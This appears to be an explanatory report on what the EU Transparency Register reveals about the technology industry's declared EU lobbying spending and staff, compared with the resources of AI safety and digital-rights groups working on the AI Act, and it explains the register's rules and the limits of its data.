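# Industry lobbying and AI safety advocacy in EU AI policy: what the Transparency Register shows

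## What does the EU Transparency Register record, and about whom?

The EU Transparency Register is a public online database of organisations that try to influence European Union institutions. Each organisation writes its own entry, giving its identity, the EU laws it works on, the number of people who do that work, and one or more financial figures. The European Parliament, the Council of the European Union and the European Commission run the database together. It includes companies that build AI, as well as charities and think tanks that want stricter rules for those companies.

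The same three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend it and have to agree on a single text. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, like those behind chatbots. Their providers have to document them, and providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these providers and organised the drafting of the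 code of practice, a 2025 document setting out how they can meet their duties.

Broadly, three camps lobby on these rules. Industry includes the companies usually grouped as Big Tech (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), younger AI developers, and trade associations such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association. AI safety groups, such as The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute (both American in origin), are non-profits whose EU work is mainly about severe or large-scale risks from advanced AI, such as models that help someone build a weapon or that their developers cannot control. Digital-rights groups, many of them members of the Brussels network European Digital Rights, work mainly on privacy, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights. The safety and digital-rights groups often oppose the same industry demands, but the safety groups tend to focus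 on the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, while the digital-rights groups tend to focus on its bans and high-risk uses.

### What counts as lobbying

The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* sets the register's rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). Its term for lobbying is "interest representation", which covers any activity meant to influence the making or carrying out of EU policy or law, or the decisions of EU institutions and agencies. This includes meetings, replies to consultations, campaigns, open letters, opinion polls, draft amendments, and research that an organisation conducts or commissions with this aim.

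That breadth matters for AI because much of the advocacy consists of policy papers. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a copy of that group's register entry as of September 2024, shows that the group declared memos on the AI Act, roundtables, workshops and social media posts as activities aimed at EU policy. The group also listed the consultation on the code of practice among its targets. The register covers work on how the Commission applies a law as well as work on the law's text.

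The register's rules exempt some people and organisations that may influence EU policy. A scientist does not have to register for answering a specific Commission request for facts or expertise, nor does a lawyer for helping a client comply with existing law. People who lobby purely on their own account are also exempt. So are governments, political parties and churches, though some of the offices and affiliated bodies that act for them are not. An American diplomat can therefore press the Commission to relax its digital rules without appearing in the register. If the US government hired a Brussels consultancy to do this, the consultancy would have to name it as a client.

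### Voluntary in law, necessary for access

Parliament and the Commission set up the joint register in 2011. When they revised it three years later, MEPs complained, in the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on the transparency register* (2014), that it was still not mandatory, and asked the Commission to propose a law by the end of 2016. In 2021 the institutions instead made another agreement, this time with the Council as a full party. Its title includes the word "mandatory", which is a little misleading because the agreement binds only the institutions that signed it. They cannot order a company to register, but they can refuse to deal with one that hasn't, a principle they call "conditionality".

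Each institution decides which activities require registration. Commissioners and members of their private offices (cabinets) may meet lobbyists only if they are registered. The Commission extended this rule to all its managers, down to heads of unit, from 1 January 2025 (EU Transparency Register, *IMPORTANT*, 2024). Interest groups must also register before joining a Commission expert group. Parliament requires registration for access passes, for speaking at or co-hosting events on its premises, and for taking part in "intergroups", informal cross-party groups of MEPs. It issues 6,000 to 7,000 passes a year, according to Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), three officials who work on the register, in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*. The Council applies similar conditions to meetings with its most senior officials, to its thematic briefings and to speaking slots at its public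 events.

MEPs are the big exception. Parliament recommends that they meet only registered lobbyists and requires them to publish their scheduled meetings, but they may still meet lobbyists who are not registered. In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, an article for the watchdog Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counts this among the system's "severe loopholes". National governments are another gap, because the agreement lets each member state decide whether its permanent representation, in effect its embassy to the EU, requires lobbyists to register.

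The penalties also work by limiting access. A small joint Secretariat, staffed by the three institutions, checks applications and investigates complaints. It can remove an organisation from the register, bar it from returning for between 20 working days and two years, and publish these measures, but it cannot impose fines. Watchdogs want a legally binding register with real sanctions, but they are unlikely to get one soon. The agreement required a review by July 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025) records that national delegations saw no need to revise it.

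### What a registrant fills in

The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, which the Secretariat writes for applicants, describe a registration form with 15 headings. A registrant gives its name, offices and goals, the networks it belongs to, its own members, and any EU grants towards its running costs. It also lists the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence. The Secretariat wants specific titles, such as "Digital Services Act", rather than broad topics such as "transport" or "climate", so a reader can usually tell whether an organisation has declared work on the AI Act. The register automatically adds the names of people with Parliament passes, seats on expert groups, and the organisation's published meetings with senior Commission officials.

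The register records staff both as a headcount and as full-time equivalents (FTE). The registrant lists each person who lobbies at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a full-time job, and the database adds up these shares to get the FTE. In 2024, The Future Society declared one person at 75%, two at 50% and one at 25%, so its four people made 2 FTE. Interns, volunteers and outside consultants count if they lobby. People who only run projects or do research with no lobbying purpose do not. There is no minimum, so one person at 10% is enough for an entry. These staffing rules are the same for multinationals and charities, but the rules on money differ.

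A corporate group or an international NGO should register once, with a single entry covering all its branches. It must update the entry each year on the entry's anniversary, so two organisations' latest figures can come from different financial years. A newly founded organisation may go up to 24 months without giving a full year's financial data, which matters in this field because many of its companies and non-profits are young.

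### Three kinds of financial data

Under heading 8 of the form, the registrant states whether it represents its own or its members' interests, its clients' interests, or no commercial interests. The answer determines which financial questions follow.

| Registrant | Figure | Form of the figure | Names it must give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, trade associations and others that promote their own or their members' interests | Yearly cost of lobbying the EU | A range | Each lobbying firm it hires, with a cost range |
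| Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients | Yearly receipts for EU lobbying | A range for each client | Every client |
| Non-commercial registrants, such as NGOs and think tanks | The organisation's whole budget | An exact sum | Each funder that gave over €10,000 and over 10% of the budget |

The figure in the top row is what people usually mean by a "lobby budget". It should include lobbyists' salaries, a share of rent and office costs, campaigns and events, travel, consultants' fees, and part of the company's trade association fees. In one of the Secretariat's examples, an office with 25 employees costs €100,000 a year to run and five full-time equivalents work on lobbying, so the company adds €20,000. In another, a trade association spends 60% of its time on lobbying, so each member adds 60% of its fee.

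The company then picks a range from a fixed scale. The ranges are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, then widen to €250,000, to €500,000 and, from €7 million, to €1 million. The scale stops at "€10 million or more", so the range alone doesn't show how far above €10 million a company's spending is. Entries occasionally give more detail. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a ranking of the biggest corporate spenders published by the German watchdog LobbyControl and the Brussels-based watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, lists the chemical industry association CEFIC at €12.29 million, a sum CEFIC specified in its declaration. Where an entry gives only a range, LobbyControl normally uses the lower end. It calls the spending "declared" throughout because registrants report their own figures and some get them wrong.

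Consultancies and law firms instead report what each client paid them for EU lobbying. They must name every client, and the Secretariat rejects entries that use phrases like "confidential information" instead of names. They also state which EU files they worked on for each client, so their entries show which AI companies have hired outside help, and for what. The same money can appear twice, once as the client's cost and once as the consultancy's revenue. The Secretariat allows this deliberately because it would rather see a sum twice than miss it. Adding up the whole register therefore gives too high a total, which is why LobbyControl left consultancies and law firms out of its ranking. Membership fees can also appear twice, in a company's entry and in its trade association's.

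Non-commercial registrants declare their organisation's entire worldwide budget instead of their lobbying costs. Purpose, not legal form, determines whether a registrant belongs to this group. A trade association can be a non-profit under national law and still represent commercial interests, because its members are businesses. An association with mixed membership qualifies as non-commercial if at least half of its members work mainly in non-commercial fields.

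The Future Society, for example, declared a 2023 budget of €1,990,992 and named five funders, who together gave €1,921,000, or 96% of it. One of them, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, gave €155,000, which is under 10% of the budget, so the group disclosed more than the rules require. The budget covered all of the organisation's work, however, and the entry gives the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. The 2 full-time equivalents (FTE) it declared are the only indication of how much of its effort went into EU policy.

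Technology companies therefore disclose roughly what they spend on lobbying, while safety groups disclose who funds them. ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for lobbying transparency, supports the disclosure of large donors but calls it "patently unfair" that trade associations are exempt from the same requirement. No rule requires a trade association to disclose that a single member supplies more than 10% of its budget.

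### The change of September 2021

This split dates from the 2021 agreement. EUbusiness' *EU Transparency Register* (2015) reported that in January 2015 the institutions had extended the duty to declare estimated lobbying costs to all registrants. For more than six years, an NGO's lobbying budget could therefore be compared with a company's. The register introduced a new entry format on 20 September 2021, and registrants had until 19 March 2022 to move to it. Non-commercial registrants stopped declaring lobbying costs when they moved.

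Accounts of the change differ on whether non-commercial organisations may still provide a lobby budget. According to the data cards on LobbyFacts, a website that copies and archives the register, they are "no longer required" to provide one, but according to the Lobby League they "can no longer" do so. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl publish both, so the difference may just be loose wording. It matters because if NGOs can still publish the figure, leaving it out is partly their own choice.

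Since 2021, non-commercial registrants have not been required to report their lobbying costs. The financial annex to the 2021 agreement requires them to supply only their total budget, main types of funding and large contributors. The dedicated field for lobbying costs, with its ranges, was removed that year, but neither the agreement nor the guidelines forbid registrants from disclosing these costs. They can still do so in the EU Transparency Register's free-text box for "financial information about your interest representation activities".

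An AI safety group could already state its Brussels lobbying costs in the register's free-text box. The Future Society used the box to explain how sponsors help pay for its annual conference, and gave no lobbying cost. A group would gain little by stating its costs there, since a sum in free text would not place it in any ranking by lobby spending. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want the EU institutions to require every registrant to declare a lobbying budget again.

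### LobbyFacts and Integrity Watch EU

The official site shows the current version of each entry. To see how an entry has changed, most researchers use LobbyFacts, which has saved the register's data every day since February 2012. It lets users rank registrants by lobby spending, staff or meetings, and it adds the Commission's published list of high-level meetings. The Secretariat points to the EU's open data portal for past declarations, so the LobbyFacts makers' claim that its history is available nowhere else seems too strong, though LobbyFacts is surely easier to use.

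The largest gap in LobbyFacts' archive runs from 20 September 2021 to 13 May 2022, when the official files lacked financial data for some registrants, according to LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*. The gap coincides with the change of format and with a period when Parliament and the Council were working on the AI Act. LobbyFacts also calculates its own totals for consultancies by adding up the lower end of each client's range. These totals are more specific than the official ones but probably much too low. Non-commercial organisations that registered early enough have an old lobby budget on their cards, but they are missing from the spending rankings after September 2021. A user who sorts by spending will therefore find hardly any safety or digital-rights groups, although the database does include them under other figures.

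Integrity Watch EU, from Transparency International EU, is the other main tool. It has covered MEPs' declared meetings and side incomes for over ten years. In May 2026 it added a section on lobbyists, which updates daily from the register and shows registrants by type, country, policy field and access to the Commission.

### The register's size and make-up

In May 2026 the register listed more than 17,500 organisations, by LobbyControl's count. Over 8,250 were companies or trade associations and fewer than 4,750 were NGOs. Kergueno found nearly the same proportions a few weeks earlier, when the two groups made up 47% and 27% of 17,269 registrants. Trade unions, think tanks, universities, consultancies, public authorities and religious bodies make up most of the rest.

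The number of registrants has grown fast. For most of the past decade, hundreds of new registrants joined each year, but in 2025 there were 4,112. Kergueno attributes this mainly to stricter conditions for meeting officials and entering Parliament, which is plausible given the timing. The growth is therefore poor evidence of more lobbying, since many of the new registrants may have lobbied for years without registering.

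The United States and the United Kingdom each have more registrants than any one of 21 member states. These counts use the addresses registrants give, so they understate the foreign presence, because a company may register through a European subsidiary, as Google does in Ireland.

The register also has no category for AI safety or digital rights. Groups of both kinds are listed among thousands of other NGOs and think tanks, including farmers' charities and medical foundations. The nearest policy field on the form is the digital economy, one of the five that registrants tick most often. To find the organisations that work on the AI Act, a researcher has to check the files that each registrant names in its entry.

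## How much does the technology industry declare spending on EU lobbying?

Technology companies and their trade associations declare spending at least €151 million a year on EU lobbying. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports this total from October 2025, when the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl last counted the whole industry. The two groups have made this count every two years since 2021, using register data from LobbyFacts. Their newer Lobby League, from June 2026, covers only companies and associations that declare €1 million or more. The 23 in the technology sector declare a total of €73 million.

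Both figures cover lobbying on every subject, not just AI. Registrants enter one sum for the year, and the form has no field for splitting it by law or topic, so nobody can calculate AI's share from the register. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), a Swedish article about a *Financial Times* analysis, reports that Google, Apple and Amazon have also lobbied on cloud services and children's safety online. Microsoft told the Commission that easier permits for data centres were a "strategic priority". AI is probably a sizeable part of the work, since Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* lists AI regulation and the code of practice among the frequent topics of the industry's meetings in early 2025.

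### The counts of 2021, 2023 and 2025

For each count, the watchdogs identify the companies and business associations that lobby on EU digital policy and add up their declared lobbying budgets.

| Study | Registrants | Declared budgets | Ten largest budgets | Lobbyists (FTE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | 612 | €97 million | €32 million | over 140 at the ten largest |
| September 2023 | 651 | €113 million | €40 million | 699 |
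| October 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €49 million | 890 |

As in the Lobby League, the watchdogs add up the lower ends of the declared ranges, except for the range below €10,000, where the lower end is zero and they use the midpoint. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) sets out this method, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a German news report, describes the same one for 2025.

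The watchdogs call their estimate conservative, which is mostly fair. A company that declares a range of €100,000 to €199,999 is counted at €100,000 but may have spent nearly twice that. However, double-counted membership fees raise the total. The totals are also not adjusted for inflation, which was high in 2022 and 2023, so the real increase from 2021 to 2025 is smaller than the 55.6% the watchdogs report.

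Part of the increase comes from a rise in the number of registrants. Euronews (2021) reported 612 companies, groups and associations in the first count, and TechCentral.ie (2025) reported 733 in the latest. The average budget rose from about €158,000 to about €206,000. At the 2021 average, the 121 extra registrants would account for roughly €19 million of the €54 million increase, and the higher average budget would account for the other €35 million or so. Some of the 121 may have lobbied for years before the stricter access rules led them to register.

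The ten largest budgets grew about as fast as the rest. They made up roughly a third of the total in all three studies, although the top ten spenders changed.

The number of lobbyists rose by 27% between 2023 and 2025. Campaigners point out that the industry's 890 full-time equivalents outnumber the 720 members of the European Parliament. The average across the industry's 733 registrants is about 1.2. A few companies have large teams, so many of the others must have one full-time equivalent or less. Digital Watch reports that 437 of the industry's lobbyists held passes to the Parliament.

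### The largest companies

The Lobby League, by LobbyControl and its partner, compares register entries from 11 May 2026 with the same registrants' entries from 11 May 2020. Over that period, the 23 technology registrants raised their declared budgets by €26.74 million, or 57.8%. Most of the increase came from four companies: Amazon (€7.25 million), Apple (€6 million), Meta (€5.75 million) and the chip designer Qualcomm (€3.25 million). The sector has no more registrants at this level than in 2020, so the growth comes from companies that were already large lobbyists.

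The table gives the lower end of each Big Tech company's declared range, in millions of euros. The first column is calculated from the increases since 2020 that LobbyControl reports.

| Company | May 2020 | 2021 study | 2025 study | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 4.25 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 or more |
| Amazon | 1.75 | 2.75 | 7 | 9 |
| Apple | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5.25 | 7 | 7 |
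| Google | – | 5.75 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The percentage increases reported in the press depend heavily on the starting year. *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) gives increases since 2020 of 414% for Amazon, 300% for Apple and 135% for Meta. These figures are correct, but their baseline is an entry from May 2020, when the latest declared costs were usually from 2019 or earlier. Measured from the 2021 study, the increase is about 227% for Amazon and 129% for Apple.

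The companies' lobbying budgets also grew at different times. Apple's doubled between the 2021 and 2023 studies and then changed little until 2026. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* reports that Amazon's budget rose by about €4.2 million between the 2023 and 2025 studies, which means that it was hardly higher in 2023 than in 2021.

Meta's figure is the least informative of the five because it is now in the register's highest range, which has no upper limit. The company could double its spending and still declare the same range, so its 135% increase is a minimum.

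Google is the exception to the general rise. Its budget was the largest in the 2021 study and fell to €4.5 million by 2025. Google now declares between €5.5 million and €6 million, the lowest range of the five. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026), published in October 2026, still gives the older figure of €4.5 million, while Andersen gives the newer range in the same month.

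The claim in Kitson's title also needs qualifying. LobbyControl reports that Bayer, the German chemical and drug company, has raised its lobbying budget by €1.71 million, or 39.7%, since 2020, which puts it at about €6 million. Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft all declare more than that, but Google doesn't.

### Why the totals differ

Four totals for "tech" or "Big Tech" lobbying appear in reports and news articles: €151 million, €73 million, €49 million and €35 million. They are compatible because each covers a different set of registrants.

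The 733 companies and associations in the October 2025 study declared €151 million in total, of which the ten largest declared €49 million. Kroet lists these ten as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. They are often called "the ten largest companies", which is slightly wrong because DigitalEurope is a trade association.

The smallest total covers only the five Big Tech companies. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, puts their 2025 spending at more than €35 million. This fits the October 2025 study, in which the lower ends of the companies' spending ranges add up to €35.5 million. By 2026 the same five declared at least €39.5 million.

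The €73 million comes from the 2026 Lobby League and covers the 23 technology registrants that declare at least €1 million. Comparing it with the €151 million suggests that about 3% of the industry's registrants account for nearly half of its declared spending. The comparison is rough because the figures are seven months apart and the League places each registrant in a single sector, so a telecoms company such as Telefónica may count as part of the digital industry in one figure but not in the other.

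The year given for these totals is often misleading too. Pisonero Hernández writes that technology companies spent €73 million "in 2026", but the League adds up the most recent year that each registrant had declared by 11 May 2026. No registrant could have declared the whole of 2026 by then, and most of the figures are probably for 2025 or 2024.

### Comparison with other sectors

Technology has the largest declared budget of any sector in the Lobby League, but its lead over finance is small.

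| Sector | Declared by registrants with €1 million or more | Change since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | €73 million | +58% |
| Finance | €66.75 million | +37% |
| Energy | €52 million | +63% |
| Chemicals and agribusiness | €46.5 million | +61% |

Spending by the energy and chemicals industries has grown slightly faster than technology's in percentage terms, but technology stands out because its spending comes from so few organisations. Its 23 registrants declare an average of €3.2 million each, compared with €1.8 million for the 37 in finance. Technology accounts for about 19% of the €381.75 million declared by all 173 companies and associations in the League.

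Campaigners have sometimes overstated this lead. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) says that the industry's spending "dwarfs all other lobby spending by the private sector". This cannot be literally true if technology accounts for only a fifth of the largest budgets. SOMO describes the sector's "lobbying footprint" as larger than that of finance, energy and chemicals. On the League's figures, technology declares more than each of the three separately, but together they declare €165.25 million, more than twice technology's total.

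A similar claim about the ten largest companies in each sector is harder to settle. Digital Watch writes that the ten largest technology companies "together outspend the top ten in pharma, finance and automotive", which can mean that they outspend each group separately or all thirty companies combined. In their 2023 press release, the watchdogs claimed only that technology's top ten outspent the top ten in finance and in the car industry, and did not say that they had added the two sectors together. Digital Watch gives no totals for the other sectors. The combined version could be true, since technology's spending is so concentrated in its largest companies, but the sector-by-sector version is safer to repeat.

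Stieffatre reports that five of the six companies with the largest EU lobby budgets in October 2025 were technology companies.

### American and European industry

American companies declare most of the money spent by the ten largest spenders. In the 2021 study, eight of the ten were American, and the others were Vodafone, from the UK, and Huawei, from China. The 2025 list had seven American companies, Samsung from South Korea, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, the only company from an EU member state. The five Big Tech companies declared 72% of the ten's €49 million. Telefónica declared between €2 million and €4.5 million, based on the range that AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* gives for the lower part of the list.

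Further down the spending ranking, the industry is much less American. Only about a fifth of the 612 registrants in the 2021 study said they were based in the United States. This probably understates the American share, because some American companies register through European subsidiaries.

Google and Meta register through Irish companies and Amazon through one in Luxembourg, while Apple and Microsoft register their American parent companies. Of the €39.5 million that the five declare, €24.5 million is therefore registered at European addresses. A researcher who sorted the register by country would count most of Big Tech's lobbying money as European. The same problem affects companies from elsewhere, such as the Chinese carmaker BYD, which Kergueno notes appears as Dutch.

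The way an analysis treats American groups with European addresses can change its result. The Dutch trade publication Emerce, whose work Kitson reports, found that American companies had more than twice as many Commission meetings per company as European ones, but only 1.6 times as many when it left those groups out.

Trade associations are even harder to divide, because their members come from both sides of the Atlantic. DigitalEurope represents European companies, but The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* lists Amazon among its members, and Kroet adds that many other large technology companies belong to it. DigitalEurope raised its declared budget by €1.2 million between the 2023 and 2025 studies. Since trade associations don't have to name their large contributors, its budget can't be assigned to either side.

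Campaigns can also obscure a company's involvement. In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI", which was presented as an appeal from European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI

The developers best known for general-purpose AI models are small spenders by these standards. Stieffatre names the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as recent arrivals in Brussels whose spending has added to the industry's total. None was among the ten largest spenders in October 2025, when the tenth-largest budget was about €2 million, so each declared at most about that much and possibly far less.

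OpenAI and Anthropic have more access to the Commission than their lobbying budgets suggest. Kitson lists them among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between the start of 2025 and September 2026, alongside companies such as Apple and Microsoft that declare spending at least €7 million.

An industry total also combines spending by companies that want different rules and may be lobbying against each other. According to Rojas (2026), in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, an article for the news agency AFP, Anthropic has focused its message in the United States on AI safety and tighter regulation, while OpenAI has pushed to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Mistral AI recently presented a 22-point plan in Brussels for speeding up AI development in Europe.

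The AI developers' lobbying budgets are a better estimate of spending on AI lobbying than Big Tech's, because AI models are the developers' main business. But they leave out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also develop such models and lobby on the same chapter of the AI Act.

Some of the developers' European lobbying also takes place in national capitals. OpenAI has been on the German Bundestag's lobby register since April 2024, through an Irish company (*OpenAI Ireland Ltd*, 2026). The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, not the EU institutions, although German ministers help decide EU laws in the Council.

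### Consultancies, business federations and think tanks

Companies also lobby through other organisations, and the headline totals treat these differently.

Each company's declared costs should already include its fees to lobbying consultancies, so adding the consultancies' revenue to the €151 million or the €73 million would count the same money twice.

The €73 million leaves out general business federations, which the Lobby League puts in a separate group of 15 with a combined €32.5 million. One is BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, which declares at least €6 million. Two others represent American companies. The US Chamber of Commerce declares €3 million, up €1.25 million in a year, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU declares €1.5 million. These federations lobby on far more than technology, but LobbyControl describes the American pressure for deregulation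 as particularly aggressive in that area. The fees technology companies pay to such federations should be partly included in their own declared budgets, but the rest of what a federation spends on digital rules is not in the technology total.

Think tanks are the least visible of these channels. Many register as non-commercial, so they fall outside all the spending counts. A technology company should include a payment to a think tank in its own lobby budget if the payment was meant to influence EU policy, but it can much more easily leave out a general donation.

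Such links can be hard to trace, as with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes many EU digital rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Digital Lobby* (2020) found that Google's register entry listed its membership of the Center, but the Center's entry did not mention Google. Corporate Europe Observatory considered this a clear breach of the register's code of conduct and filed a complaint against the Center and its affiliate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. LobbyControl still describes the Center as funded by Big Tech. In April 2025 the Center published a blog post that opposed the EU's data protection fines on American companies and called on the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws".

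The 10% threshold for naming funders would reveal a single dominant donor, but not necessarily a group of smaller ones. Five companies could each give 9% of a think tank's income, or 45% in total, without being named in its entry.

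## How large are the AI safety groups' declared resources, and can they be set beside industry's?

Three AI safety groups that work on EU AI policy (the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Centre for the Governance of AI) together declare the equivalent of 6.35 full-time lobbyists. The technology industry declares 890, about 140 times as many. Staff numbers are the best comparison because the register applies the same staffing rules to companies and charities. Money is harder to compare because these groups declare their whole budgets, while companies declare only their lobbying spending.

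### The groups' staff and budgets

The table lists lobbying staff from the EU register and total budgets from either the register or the organisations' own accounts. For the Future of Life Institute, it gives the donations the institute reports in Germany. The last three organisations show the size of related non-profits, though they are not mainly AI safety groups.

| Organisation | Lobbying staff (FTE) | Whole budget |
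| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | 3.25 (May 2025) | €20.3 million in donations (2024) |
| The Future Society | 2 (September 2024) | €1.99 million (2023) |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | about 1.1 | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | – | €7.28 million (2025) |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | 5.5 (entry with 2020 costs) | €2.39 million (2025) |
| BEUC, the European consumer organisation | 24.75 (entry with 2019 costs) | – |

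Most of the lobbyists the safety groups declare do this work only part of the time. The Future of Life Institute's 3.25 full-time equivalents come from six people. At The Future Society, nobody spent more than 75% of a full-time job on EU lobbying. Its LobbyFacts entry shows four lobbyists, ranging from the head of the organisation to an analyst. Their declared time included research and interviews as well as advisory work.

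Figures this small are also imprecise. The EU Transparency Register tells registrants to round each person's working time to one of five percentages. Rounding to the nearest one can change a person's declared time by up to 12.5 percentage points, so the true total for The Future Society's four people could be between about 1.5 and 2.5 FTE. Across the industry's 733 registrants, such errors should largely cancel out.

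The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a much larger staff. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 35 full-time equivalents for that year, but this includes all staff, even those in finance and communications. Advanced AI is one of its four programmes, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Some of its AI work has little to do with stricter rules. Its main AI report of 2025 was a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a European public research institution modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva.

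The table leaves out SaferAI, a French non-profit, and Pour Demain, a think tank of Swiss origin, which also work on EU AI policy, so 6.35 FTE is a minimum for the safety side. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has so far worked mostly outside the EU. Its *2025 Impact report* describes briefings for over 200 parliamentarians, a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers and hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The group plans to establish a presence in all the other G7 countries, including Germany, France and Italy. Lobbying those three countries' parliaments would mostly fall outside the EU register, even though their governments vote on EU law.

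Digital-rights and consumer groups have more lobbyists than the safety groups, though the available figures are old. LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*, whose cost figures are for 2020, lists six lobbyists, or 5.5 full-time equivalents. EDRi has probably grown since then. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 full-time employees and one part-time employee, though many of them work on campaigns, administration or support for member groups.

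BEUC is larger still. LobbyFacts' *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)* lists 33 lobbyists, or 24.75 full-time equivalents. But BEUC also lobbies on food, energy, medicines, financial services and much else, and AI is one item on its long list of priorities.

EDRi, a critic of industry, is also partly funded by it. Companies gave 17% of EDRi's income in 2025, including €250,000 from Vodafone Germany, whose parent company was among the ten technology companies that spent the most on lobbying in the 2021 study. BEUC accepts no corporate funding, according to its *Financial Information*.

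### Why a whole budget is not a lobby budget

A non-profit's total budget covers research, conferences, administration, grants to other organisations and work outside the EU, as well as lobbying. Transparency International EU warns in its Integrity Watch EU database, *Lobbyists*, that only a "mere fraction" of such a budget goes to EU lobbying. It calls side-by-side comparisons of these budgets with industry's lobbying costs "factually misleading".

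The Future of Life Institute is the clearest example of why a charity's total funding can't be compared with companies' lobbying budgets. It received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, while the five Big Tech companies in the October 2025 study of the technology industry had declared combined lobbying budgets of at least €35.5 million. The institute came nowhere near outspending those companies in Brussels. A charity's whole budget is properly compared with everything a company spends worldwide, including on data centres.

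Three organisations have published figures that give some idea of how large the "mere fraction" is.

| Organisation | Lobbying or advocacy | Whole budget | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDRi, 2025 | €670,410 | €2.39 million | 28% |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | €939,563 | €7.12 million | 13% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | €446,619 | €20.3 million in donations | 2% |

On these figures, treating the whole budget as lobbying costs would overstate EDRi's lobbying spending by a factor of about 3.5 and the Future of Life Institute's by a factor of about 45. No standard percentage would therefore turn a non-profit's budget into an estimate of its lobbying spending.

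The three organisations also define the spending differently. EDRi's figure is for "advocacy work" on all its subjects, from data protection to spyware. It spent a further 23% of its money on campaigns and communications, at least some of which would count as lobbying under the register's rules. Lobbying could therefore make up as much as half of its spending. The rest went on administration, fundraising and developing its network.

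The Centre for Future Generations gives its figure in its *Standard form publication requirement*, a form that Dutch charities publish for tax purposes. The form's "lobbying and advocacy" category covers all four technologies the centre works on and isn't limited to the EU. The share seems fairly stable, since it was also 13% in 2024 even though total spending grew by nearly half between the two years.

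The Dutch form may still leave out some lobbying costs. The foundation puts €4.77 million, two thirds of its spending, under "gifts" and reports personnel costs of €1.97 million, but its annual report lists €3.9 million for staff and contractors. The most likely explanation is that the foundation passes money to a related organisation that employs part of the team, so some lobbyists' salaries would be among the gifts. The annual report also gives slightly higher total spending than the form, €7.28 million against €7.12 million.

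The term "whole budget" is ambiguous when an organisation's income and spending differ, because the register's guidelines define it as annual income and expenditure. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, spent €7.28 million in 2025 but took in €5.58 million and drew the rest from its reserves, so its budget could be either figure.

Adding up several groups' budgets can also count the same money twice, because some groups fund others. The Future of Life Institute gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, and that money is in both their budgets. EDRi passed on more than €200,000 to its members and partners in 2025.

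### A comparison by staff

A comparison by full-time equivalents avoids most of these problems. The result depends mainly on which non-profits belong on the other side from industry.

The table starts with the three safety groups and adds one organisation at a time. The Centre for Future Generations' figure of about 4.6 FTE is an estimate that applies the lobbying and advocacy share of its spending, 13%, to its 35 staff.

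| Organisations counted | Total FTE | Industry lobbyists for each FTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three AI safety groups | 6.35 | 140 |
| Plus the Centre for Future Generations (estimate) | 11 | 81 |
| Plus EDRi | 16.5 | 54 |
| Plus BEUC | 41.2 | 22 |

The ratio of 140 to 1 is the right one for comparing industry's lobbyists with those of the three safety groups. For how many people in Brussels argue for stricter technology rules, 22 to 1 is closer, but it is still too high because it leaves out dozens of other digital-rights, consumer and human-rights groups. These include EDRi's member organisations, since EDRi's 5.5 FTE cover only its Brussels office. About 20 of those members and a few allies work together on the AI Act in what the network calls its AI core group.

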